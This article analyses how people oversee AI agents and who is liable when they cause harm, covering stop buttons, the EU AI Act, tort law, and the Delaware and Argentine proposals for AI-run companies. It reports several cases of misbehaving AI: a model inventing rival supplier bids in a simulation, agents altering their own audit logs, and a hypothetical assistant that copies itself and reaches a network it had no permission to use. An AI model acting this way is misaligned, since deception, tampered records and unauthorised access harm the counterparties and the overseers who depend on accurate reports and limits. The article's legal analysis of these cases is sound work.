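The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. On a platform with a million transactions a day, about 400 more would go through in that time. If the monitor took 30 minutes to notice the problem, nearly 21,000 would already have gone through. Halving that 30 minutes would prevent far more transactions than eliminating the 35 seconds. At the rate Knight Capital was losing money, 35 seconds would have cost about $6 million. Its staff could see the unwanted positions growing on a screen, but the firm still lost $460 million. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that an available takeover button does not prove that anyone has effective control.

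Control Room also works because OpenAI runs both the models and the computers. It covers the company's research jobs, and OpenAI has other ways to take down the models it offers to customers. No one has a similar switch for an economy whose agents run on several companies' models and on open models that anybody can download. Cutting off a model's output also does not undo what the agent has already done. If an agent is stopped after it cancels the hotel's old laundry service but before it books the new one, the hotel is left without a laundry service.

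### What the EU AI Act requires

European lawmakers thought of that problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to this job must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

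- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

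Outside remote identification, Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision, so an organisation could comply by enabling people to intervene, if the oversight suited the risk. That is realistic, given the numbers above. But making reviewers aware of automation bias is a weak remedy. The experiments suggest that the effort needed to disagree and whether people form their own opinion first matter more, and the article specifies neither. It also sets no minimum number of reviewers or minimum time per case. A benefits office could train one official, provide a stop button and assign them 2,000 decisions a day, which leaves less than 15 seconds for each. The dispute would then be about whether that oversight was "effective".

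The rule also covers only part of the economy. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says high-risk uses include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, essential services and the courts, along with safety components in certain products. An agent like Mona, which hired baristas for the café in Stockholm, would probably count as high-risk when it chose among applicants, but not when it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves. The list does not include setting hotel rates or trading shares.

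Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and several national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before the deadline, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Companies will have a reason to argue that replacing an agent's model is not a significant change. Andon Labs replaced the models of the agents running its shop and its café within a few months of opening them.

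## Who answers for harm under existing law?

When an AI agent harms somebody despite stop buttons and human overseers, courts decide who answers for it under contract law, criminal law, or tort law, which covers compensation for wrongs outside contracts. Most of these rules come from a time when a person made every decision, so a court could ask what that person knew and intended.

### A purchasing agent invents a rival bid

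Suppose a hotel company hands its purchasing to an AI agent and tells it to cut costs. A laundry has been charging the hotel $4,700 a month. The agent tells the laundry that a competitor has offered to do the work for $3,900, and the laundry agrees to match that price for a year. There was no such offer, and the laundry is $9,600 worse off. Nobody at the hotel read the agent's message or told it to lie.

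According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in the Vending-Bench simulation while reaching a record average balance of $11,182. When a person does this on purpose, it can be fraud. In 1952, the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had invented a better offer from somebody else.

### Finding the company behind the agent

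The laundry knows whom to pursue because the hotel's name is on the contract. The hotel can't escape the contract by arguing that no person agreed to it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which deals mainly with Indian law, reaches a similar result. Software can't consent to being anyone's legal agent, but a court would probably treat it as the company's instrument, and the orders it places within its remit would bind the company.

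Identifying the agent responsible gets harder when several firms' agents are involved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home network. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults other companies' agents, and ends up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network without permission. Each company's system reports that it stayed within its instructions. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

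The hotel's agent could similarly have picked up the false offer from a price-comparison agent, which got it from a third company's software. The laundry could still sue the hotel, which passed the statement on, and leave the hotel to recover the money from the others. A victim with no contract has to work out which firms contributed. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that under English law, if several parties each breached a duty and contributed to one harm, it may be enough to prove that each made a "material contribution". But the victim still has to find them and show that they were careless.

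An agent that pays from a digital wallet may have no known operator. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that unless some infrastructure ties agents to legal persons in real time, neither the harm they do nor the value they produce will be attributable to anyone identifiable. A supplier can refuse customers who won't identify themselves, but someone harmed by a stranger's agent may never have had the chance to refuse to deal with it.

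### Getting an explanation

The laundry has to suspect something before it can demand an explanation, and no general rule makes the hotel search its agent's messages for lies and report them to the victims. The laundry's owner might learn that there was no offer only by meeting the competitor at a trade fair. If she sues, the hotel will normally have to hand over relevant documents, including the agent's instructions and message log. The log should show what the agent wrote, though not necessarily why. It may also be unreliable, since Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) mentions recent reports of agents that manipulated their own audit logs.

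Suing may also cost more than the laundry lost. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) estimates that staff alone cost about $10,500 for an eight-hour court day in California. Claims of this size therefore depend on cheap procedures, one of which produced the best-known decision about a company's AI.

### What Air Canada had to pay

When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But according to the page it linked to, the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied well within the 90 days. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused the refund.

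Moffatt brought a small claim against the airline, without a lawyer, at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. Rivers saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, 15 months after the flights.

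Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this a remarkable submission and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are his paraphrase, although a news report quoted by the California Senate's analysts attributes them to the airline.

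Air Canada did not explain its argument, say how the chatbot worked, or produce the contract terms it relied on. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts. This one is a good guide to how a court would treat a company whose software misleads a customer, but a poor guide if the company could prove it had tested the software carefully.

The laundry's claim resembles Moffatt's because the laundry also relied on a false statement from a company's software. The laundry would be in a stronger position under English law. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a business that induces a contract with a false statement must pay damages unless it proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. The hotel would struggle to prove this because nobody there had any belief about the offer. The laundry would not need to show that anyone meant to deceive it.

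### "The AI did it"

Since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The state Senate's analysts knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, so the law is a precaution.

The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that courts would refuse to hear any evidence about what the AI had done. The final text, which AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) reproduces, still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The hotel, which may not argue that the agent decided to lie by itself, can therefore make much the same defence by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the lie.

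Victims can also lose compensation when a jury divides the blame, which American juries often do by percentage. Suppose jurors assign 60 per cent to the hotel and 40 per cent to the agent, which can't pay its $3,840. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, explains that the hotel must pay this share if the law treats the agent as an employee, because an employer is liable for all of an employee's fault. If nobody pays it, the laundry receives only $5,760.

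### Is the agent like an employee?

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, or *respondeat superior* in the United States. If a human buyer had invented the rival bid, the laundry would not have to show that the hotel had been careless.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-sponsored group of legal experts, published a statement in July 2026 that rejects the comparison for English law. An employer takes over a liability that the employee already has, and software that isn't a legal person has none to take over. There are exceptions for duties that an organisation can't delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, but the hotel owes the laundry no such duty. Mishcon de Reya explains that an organisation with such a duty is probably liable for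 what an AI does even if it used the AI carefully.

*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) raises a different doubt, arguing that an agent's actions are autonomous and perhaps unforeseeable, so the employer may lack the control on which the rule depends. The point about control is not very convincing, because a hotel can cap its agent's spending, read its messages and switch it off, much as it can set limits for a human buyer, monitor their work and dismiss them. The hotel can't fully predict what the agent will do, but it can't fully predict its staff either, and the law makes it pay for harm they cause at work.

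Britain's competition authority nonetheless tells businesses, in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, that they are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company built it, and that they can be fined up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the guidance concerns consumers, so it does not address harm to a business such as the laundry.

### When the hotel was careful

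Where neither employer's liability nor a contract applies, a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under a well-known American test, from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand, it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. This is the earlier formula for when a check pays for itself, except that it counts everybody's losses, not only the firm's.

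Suppose a person could check each negotiation for $30 and would catch 70 per cent of invented offers, each of which costs a supplier $9,600.

| How often the agent invents an offer (illustrative) | Average loss a check prevents | Is it careless to skip the check? | Who bears the loss without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 negotiation in 100 | $67.20 | Yes | The hotel |
| 1 negotiation in 1,000 | $6.72 | No | The supplier |

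In the second row the hotel has behaved reasonably, but the supplier still bears the loss. The taskforce accepts this result. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes it as saying that without fault, and outside the narrow scope of product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would make the hotel pay in both rows. The hotel might still not bring back the human checker, because paying for an occasional lie would be cheaper than checking every negotiation.

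The harm must also have been foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one instruction, and its user can't anticipate them all. The taskforce asks only whether someone could have foreseen acts of that kind. If so, it thinks the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the taskforce's analogy with children, whose deliberate acts usually don't relieve an adult of responsibility for the consequences.

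Harm becomes more foreseeable as people learn what agents do. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that deployers ought to know agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions, because such incidents have already been published. After the reports about Vending-Bench, a hotel could hardly claim that an invented bid was unforeseeable. The first victims of a new kind of misconduct will therefore have weaker claims than later victims.

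The company that trained the underlying model is harder to hold liable. Freshfields reports the taskforce's view that such developers are less likely to be liable for unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose model. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern them, but that defence concerns serious risks of physical injury. The laundry lost only money, and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses between strangers.

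### Product liability from 9 December 2026

The EU is about to extend strict liability to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If the case is too technical for ordinary proof, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if a manufacturer doesn't comply.

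The directive does not help the laundry, because only natural persons can claim under it and it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not financial loss by itself. If the agent had instead ordered the wrong detergent and the detergent had burned a guest's skin, the guest might have a claim against the agent's developer. The developer could still avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

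The directive covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Many governments have been slow to write it into national law, and until they do, people generally can't rely on it directly against a private company. In June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft as of 4 December. Britain may follow the EU. The Law Commission proposed strict liability for software in October, and its final report is due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

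In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume a causal link and order disclosure about high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page. The Parliament's consumer committee thought the proposal premature and unnecessary. The Commission withdrew it, and the official notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

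The laundry would have gained little from it, because the laundry's difficulty is discovering the lie, not linking the lie to its loss. A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring agent would have gained more, because hiring is a high-risk use and the product directive does not cover discrimination alone.

### Who can be punished?

If the hotel repays $9,600, it has only given back what its agent gained, so lying is still profitable if half of all such lies go undiscovered. This is one reason the law also punishes fraud, but fraud requires an intent to deceive. The taskforce's view is that even a civil claim for deceit would succeed only if the developer or user intended the false statement or was reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it.

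*Operational Agency* (2026) describes how courts attribute an employee's acts, or a senior officer's intent, to a company, which has no mind of its own. When software writes a message, there may be no person whose acts or intent can be attributed. In Britain, since September 2025, a large company has been guilty of failing to prevent fraud if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit and it had no reasonable procedures to prevent this. A hotel group could face an unlimited fine if a human buyer invented a bid, but there would apparently be no offence if an AI agent did, because software can't commit fraud.

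In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court asked what the programmer knew and expected when he wrote the software. This approach worked because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. It is harder to apply to the hotel's AI agent, because the manager only wrote "cut costs" and no programmer composed the message to the laundry.

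Prosecutors can still reach people who use agents to cheat on purpose. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) also treats deliberate misuse as a separate case. A manager who read an agent's log and let its lies continue would also risk prosecution. That gives managers a reason not to read the log, although some courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Delaware's draft bill is meant to address this problem through presumptions about what an AI knew and intended.

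Regulators can avoid having to prove intent by requiring companies to have controls and penalizing those that lack them. The SEC penalized Knight Capital this way, without having to show that anyone meant to buy $3.5 billion of shares. No comparable rule covers AI agents that make purchases.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because if neither the maker nor the operator can predict what a machine will do, neither seems to deserve the blame, and blaming the machine makes no sense. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* makes a similar argument about the law, that an organisation may profit from an AI's actions and still avoid liability because nobody can trace the harm to the training data, the deployment or some other cause.

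Others counter that people chose to use the machine. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who says the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among human beings". Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the British statement, told the Law Gazette that in the real world a user decided to deploy the AI. He considered the difficulty of proving causation more theoretical than real, since courts have dealt with it in cases about asbestos and cancer. But he acknowledged the question of what happens when deploying the AI was perfectly reasonable.

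Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues from history that tort law will adapt to AI as it did to factories, cars and the internet. That history is less reassuring for people injured before the law changed. One of Lior's examples is workers' compensation, which legislatures created because injured workers so often lost negligence cases. That change took decades and needed legislatures as well as judges.

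The two sides are partly talking about different things, compensation and blame. The hotel signed the contract and would probably have to pay the laundry, while nobody at the hotel lied, so there is a gap in blame. But employers have paid for their employees' wrongs for centuries without deserving blame for each one, and a legislature could make companies strictly liable for their agents in the same way. The most serious gap is for a stranger who loses money, has no contract with anyone involved, and can't show that the company was careless.

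When responsibility is unclear, a company may also try to blame the nearest person, even if they barely controlled the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". At the hotel, that person would probably be a purchasing manager nominally supervising thousands of messages a day.

### A company with too little to lose

The claim that whoever profits from an agent can always be held accountable also assumes that they can pay. Suppose the hotel group moves its purchasing into a subsidiary with $20,000 in the bank, and the agent tells the same lie to 50 laundries, which lose $480,000 between them. Even if all the laundries win in court, each gets about $400 before legal costs.

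The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 how this weakens deterrence. A $25,000 control that prevented every one of those lies would be well worth buying for everybody together. But the subsidiary can lose only $20,000, so an owner who cared only about profit would not buy it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Even an honest small start-up that runs a few agents could be judgment-proof by accident.

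Courts sometimes make a parent company pay when it has used a subsidiary as a sham, but rarely just because the subsidiary has too little money. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets governments set up compensation schemes for injured people when the liable company is insolvent, but it does not cover the laundries. The laundries could sue the parent for its own part in setting up the agent, but they would have to prove that it had been careless.

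## What would the Delaware and Argentine proposals change?

A hotel group can already put its AI purchasing agent into a subsidiary with only $20,000, because American states let people form a limited liability company (LLC) with almost no money in it. In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina proposed special rules for companies that AI agents run, but neither proposal had become law by early December. Delaware's rules would matter well outside the state, since 68 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had their legal home there in 2022, according to Fasken.

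The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC) and a state-run trial in which businesses could use one. No court has interpreted the draft and legislators may rewrite it, so the reading below is provisional.

### One owner and an AI manager

An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member, which puts in the money and receives the profit. The member chooses an AI agent as manager, and the manager runs the business "without routine human supervision or intervention".

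A person can manage an AIC only temporarily. If the AIC loses its agent, the member must run the business and appoint a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days without an agent, a court may dissolve the company. An ordinary company can choose how much to leave to software, but an AIC must leave its management to software, so the law, rather than competition, would keep people out of that role.

The member still has considerable control. It can replace the agent, change its training, amend the company's stated purpose and close the company at any time. Only the member may sue to enforce the AIC's rights, although the principal drafter, the Wilmington lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could even file lawsuits.

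The draft also requires a living person, the "member representative", to act for the member. The AIC must give this person's name, address and telephone number to its registered agent, the local firm that accepts legal papers for it. The firm forwards any lawsuit to both the AIC and the representative, whose job is more to receive papers than to supervise the AIC. The representative has to answer to Delaware's courts, but nothing in the draft makes that person pay for what the AIC does.

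The manager must document every action in a signed record. The member's company must keep all records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the trial. Such records could have helped the laundry that lost $9,600 to an invented bid, but no one is required to read them. The member may read them and state officials may request them, but outsiders would have to sue for access because records given to the state do not become public.

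### A 30-month trial

AICs could exist only inside a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. The trial would last 30 months, and each test within it could last at most 24. Only a Delaware entity could apply, so a person would first have to form an ordinary company to own the AIC.

The draft also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, an AIC could sell to a hotel chain but not to a hotel guest. The drafters may not have meant this, since the text also mentions consumer complaints. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) reports that the subcommittee behind the bill wants participants who will help Delawareans, for example in health care and education.

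An AIC may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. Delaware's corporation law defines banking narrowly, as taking deposits or issuing notes that circulate as money, so AICs with the usual licences could still lend, offer insurance and trade shares. Applicants may also ask to be exempted from licences or any other state rule. The agency that enforces a rule can veto its waiver, and criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages stay in force. Spotlight Delaware asked two members of the subcommittee which rules applicants might want waived, and neither could say.

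A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the head of the state's AI Commission would also have seats. The governor and the Secretary of State would appoint the other six members and could dismiss them at any time. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide on an application.

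Under § 8004, its rules and decisions fall outside Delaware's Administrative Procedures Act, which sets the procedure for new regulations and lets courts review officials' decisions. A separate section rules out any appeal against an approval or a refusal. Applicants accept this by applying, but a neighbour of a dangerous AIC does not. The neighbour could complain to the committee and sue for damages after an accident, but could not ask a court to overturn the approval beforehand. The Court of Chancery would hear any court dispute over an AIC's transactions, with appeals going to the Delaware Supreme Court, which the Chief Justice heads.

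The draft also makes the committee's final report due as late as six months after the last test ends, but the act expires 36 months after enactment. If the state takes the full six months allowed to start the trial, legislators may have to decide whether to renew the law before they have the report.

### What an AI agent knows and intends

The draft would make deceit by an agent easier to prove. Under § 81-103, the law would presume that an agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. It would also presume that the agent intended its actions and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

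Suppose the hotel had done its purchasing through an AIC. The agent had no record of a competing offer at $3,900, so the law would presume it knew there was none. Any prudent person would expect the laundry to cut its price on hearing of such an offer, so the law would presume the agent intended that result. The laundry could argue deceit without identifying a human who lied. Because the manager is legally the AIC's agent, the AIC would probably be liable.

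These presumptions go further than the rules for people. A human manager is not presumed to know everything he could work out, but an agent that can compare 10,000 supplier contracts overnight might count as knowing about a contradiction between two of them. This would give owners who fear lawsuits a small reason to choose less capable agents.

The presumptions would help less in a criminal trial. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their acts. The presumptions also apply only to the agent and, for knowledge, the AIC. They do not show what the member knew or intended, and the member is likely to hold most of the money.

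### An AIC with $250,000 causes $2 million of harm

Suppose an AIC with $250,000 in cash and no debts controls the cooling in food warehouses. Its agent switches off the wrong unit and spoils $2 million of a wholesaler's food, and a court finds the AIC liable. The draft lets the Secretary of State set a minimum capital amount, assumed here to be $100,000.

Under § 81-303, the $2 million is the AIC's debt alone. The wholesaler also cannot argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument, or that it acted as the member's agent, if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the accident happened. Part of that test is

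**total assets > total liabilities, including contingent ones + minimum capital amount**

The AIC had $250,000 against a required $100,000, so it passed. The wholesaler gets $250,000, or 12.5 cents on the dollar, before legal costs.

The member is still liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. It is also liable for its own conduct, for example if it carelessly skipped a safety test. These exceptions don't help the wholesaler if the member was careful. The wholesaler might do better with another part of the capital test, which requires "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". A company that can ruin $2 million of food in one night arguably needs more than $250,000 in capital. If a court agreed, the member would lose part of its protection, but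 the wholesaler would still have to prove that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent.

Section 81-402 also requires the member to make further contributions "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized". Under § 81-403 the member is liable to the AIC for these contributions, and the AIC's creditors may enforce the obligation. Once the AIC owes $2 million, it needs just over $2.1 million in assets and is $1.85 million short. If the wholesaler can make the member pay that in, the AIC can pay the whole claim and keep its $100,000 minimum, so the liability shield would not have saved the member any money.

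| Case (illustrative) | Member pays | Wholesaler receives |
|---|---|---|
| The shield holds | Nothing | $250,000 |
| The shield holds, but the member had already withdrawn all the profit the minimum allowed | Nothing | About $100,000 |
| The wholesaler enforces the duty to refill | $1.85 million | $2 million |
| The same, but the member has only $300,000 | $300,000 | $550,000 |
| The member knew that the work was outside the AIC's stated purpose | $1.75 million | $2 million |

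The text supports both sides. The drafters gave creditors an express right to enforce the duty and counted contingent liabilities in the capital test, which would be odd if they meant the duty to cover only small trading losses. But § 81-303 protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "directly or indirectly, by way of contribution or otherwise", and the rules for closing an AIC let late claimants recover from the member only what it received after the closure began. That limit would make little sense if the member had to cover every claim in full. The member can also close the AIC the day after the accident, and would no doubt argue that it does not have to keep a closed company well funded.

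Another clause could undo the duty to refill. It requires the AIC to reimburse the member for amounts the member incurs in lawsuits because it is the member, and the exceptions do not include that duty. Read literally, the clause means that if the wholesaler forced the member to pay in $1.85 million, the member could claim the money back from the AIC. A court would probably not allow this, but the draft should rule it out explicitly.

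Lawyers' descriptions of the bill have not settled the question. Zeberkiewicz compared the shield to that of any LLC, whose owners "are not automatically liable" for its debts. Fasken lists failure to keep the AIC adequately capitalised among the "fairly limited exceptions" to the member's protection. On Fasken's view, a member that refused to pay the $1.85 million might lose the shield and have to pay anyway.

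If the duty covers large claims, an AIC protects its owner less than an ordinary LLC does, and a well-advised company would run its agent through an LLC instead. If it doesn't, an AIC is roughly an LLC with a cash minimum, a log and a named contact. In both cases, the people behind the member would have their own limited liability, because the member must be a company during the trial. The state checks the member's finances when the member applies, but the draft has no express rule that they must stay sound. The draft allows AICs to buy liability insurance but does not require it.

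### Supporters, critics and Norm Ai

The project began in 2025, when Governor Matt Meyer signed a resolution asking Delaware's AI Commission to draft sandbox legislation (DeRobertis, *Gov. Meyer signs resolution to test AI in key industries*). *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) made the public case for the resulting proposal. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay founded Norm Ai, a company that builds laws and regulations into AI systems.

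They argue that agents will do business anyway, possibly offshore and anonymously, and that a legal form gives victims "a defined target" for their claims. Nay argued in 2023 that several states' laws don't clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no person in charge. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, told its June meeting that agents already trade and that nobody is clearly accountable when something goes wrong.

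Norm Ai's exact role is unclear. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that a partnership "led by Norm Ai" was developing the framework for industry to engage with AICs. Drafting the bill was separate work, which Spotlight Delaware attributes mainly to Zeberkiewicz. Delaware Public Media reports that Nay is not on the subcommittee and that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September, three months after the date of the draft. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports that the state government would not say what agreements it had with the company. The public has reason to ask about Norm Ai's role because it could gain if companies entering the trial needed software like its own.

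Delaware has a financial interest in the proposal. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on companies bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez called a new kind of company potentially "a huge benefit" to the state. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 10,000 of them would bring in only $10 million, or 0.5% of that $2 billion. The revenue would be significant only if the trial led to a permanent law that many companies used. But under the draft, one official would chair the committee that admits AICs, set the minimum capital that protects people they harm, and collect the tax.

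Critics mostly object to the liability shield. The law professor David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Andrew Baker, also a law professor, expected "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, thinks it would encourage riskier models. None of them addresses the duty to refill, which could make the shield much less generous than it looks.

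The critics have a better case on agency law. If a company moved its agent into a well-funded AIC, a victim could no longer argue that the AIC was acting for the company. Supporters can reply that companies already get much of this protection from an LLC, which requires no cash minimum or log. Callahan's argument has a similar weakness, because victims with nobody to sue are mainly those harmed by agents whose operators are unknown, and those operators are the least likely to apply to a state committee.

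Christopher Bruner, a company law scholar at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there was no overall plan for regulating the consequences and that the public knows little about which companies would be admitted. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz had no firm answer, though he doubted that any company would try. Under the draft, the main obstacle to a company that did try would be the committee's judgement.

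In October James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Meyer for all the administration's documents on the proposal by 9 November. Meyer pointed out that Comer was days from an election and said he would wait until the politics had calmed down.

The bill has no number or named sponsor yet. The legislature named on the draft finished its session on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026), and Fasken expects the proposal to come up when lawmakers return in January 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it needs the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house.

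### Argentina's company without employees

Argentine law does not provide for a company without people, as El Cronista explains. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill that would change this as part of a complete replacement of the country's 1972 companies law. The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* summarises the whole bill, most of which is unrelated to AI.

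Under Article 14, which MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes, any type of company counts as an "automated company" if it works through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operations. The article does not create a new kind of legal person, but the company's name must include the word "Automatizada". iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that, according to researchers at the University of Buenos Aires, the original text allowed boards of directors made up of AI agents.

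Under the Argentine proposal, an automated company would be liable, with its own assets, for damage that its AI systems cause. The article, as MDZ quotes it, doesn't make this liability depend on fault. If courts read it literally, a victim could claim even from a company that had been careful, which English law would usually not allow. But the quoted text neither requires the company to have any particular amount of money nor lets creditors claim more from its owners. If the cooling company were Argentine and had $250,000, the wholesaler would get $250,000.

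The bill also recognises decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose rules for voting and sharing profits run as code on a blockchain. *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as the bill's most autonomous format, yet it requires more people than the automated company does. A DAO needs human administrators, who must appear in the public register and answer for deliberate harm, abuse of their powers and breaches of the law. It also needs a promoter, who signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for obligations from the formation stage. This liability ends once the DAO is properly registered. Someone injured a year later could claim against the DAO's assets, and against an administrator who had done wrong, but not against the promoter.

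The automated company, which has no such list of people, drew most of the criticism. Ricardo Nissen, who twice ran the main companies registry under earlier governments, told senators in August that the bill's main purpose was "that the businessman answers for nothing", according to La Nación's *Senado*. The lawyer Sebastián Balbín defended it at the same hearing, arguing that the existing law was written for an economy that no longer exists. The head of the financial intelligence unit said it would help officials monitor companies.

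Later that month the government reversed its position. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that AI-run companies will have to name a responsible person. The effect depends on what that person is responsible for. Someone who only receives court papers would resemble Delaware's member representative. Someone who had to pay for harm the company caused would want to know what the agent was doing, or would refuse the job.

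A rival bill in Argentina's Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies. The *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)* requires an identifiable responsible human domiciled in Argentina, which would make it harder to name someone abroad whom Argentine victims could not find.

The government's bill was still in a Senate committee in late September. Meanwhile, the companies registry has introduced parts of the wider reform by resolution, including simpler company formation and capital contributions in cryptocurrency, according to Ámbito's *El Gobierno avanzó con varias de las modificaciones que propuso en junio*. Ámbito does not list automated companies among the main changes.

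Wyoming already lets software manage some companies. In 2021 it allowed DAOs to register as LLCs and leave their management to code on a blockchain, as long as somebody could update the code. That code follows fixed rules, whereas the agents in the Delaware and Argentine bills could decide for themselves what to buy and whom to hire.

### Which human roles each bill removes

| Role | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill as sent to Congress |
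|---|---|---|
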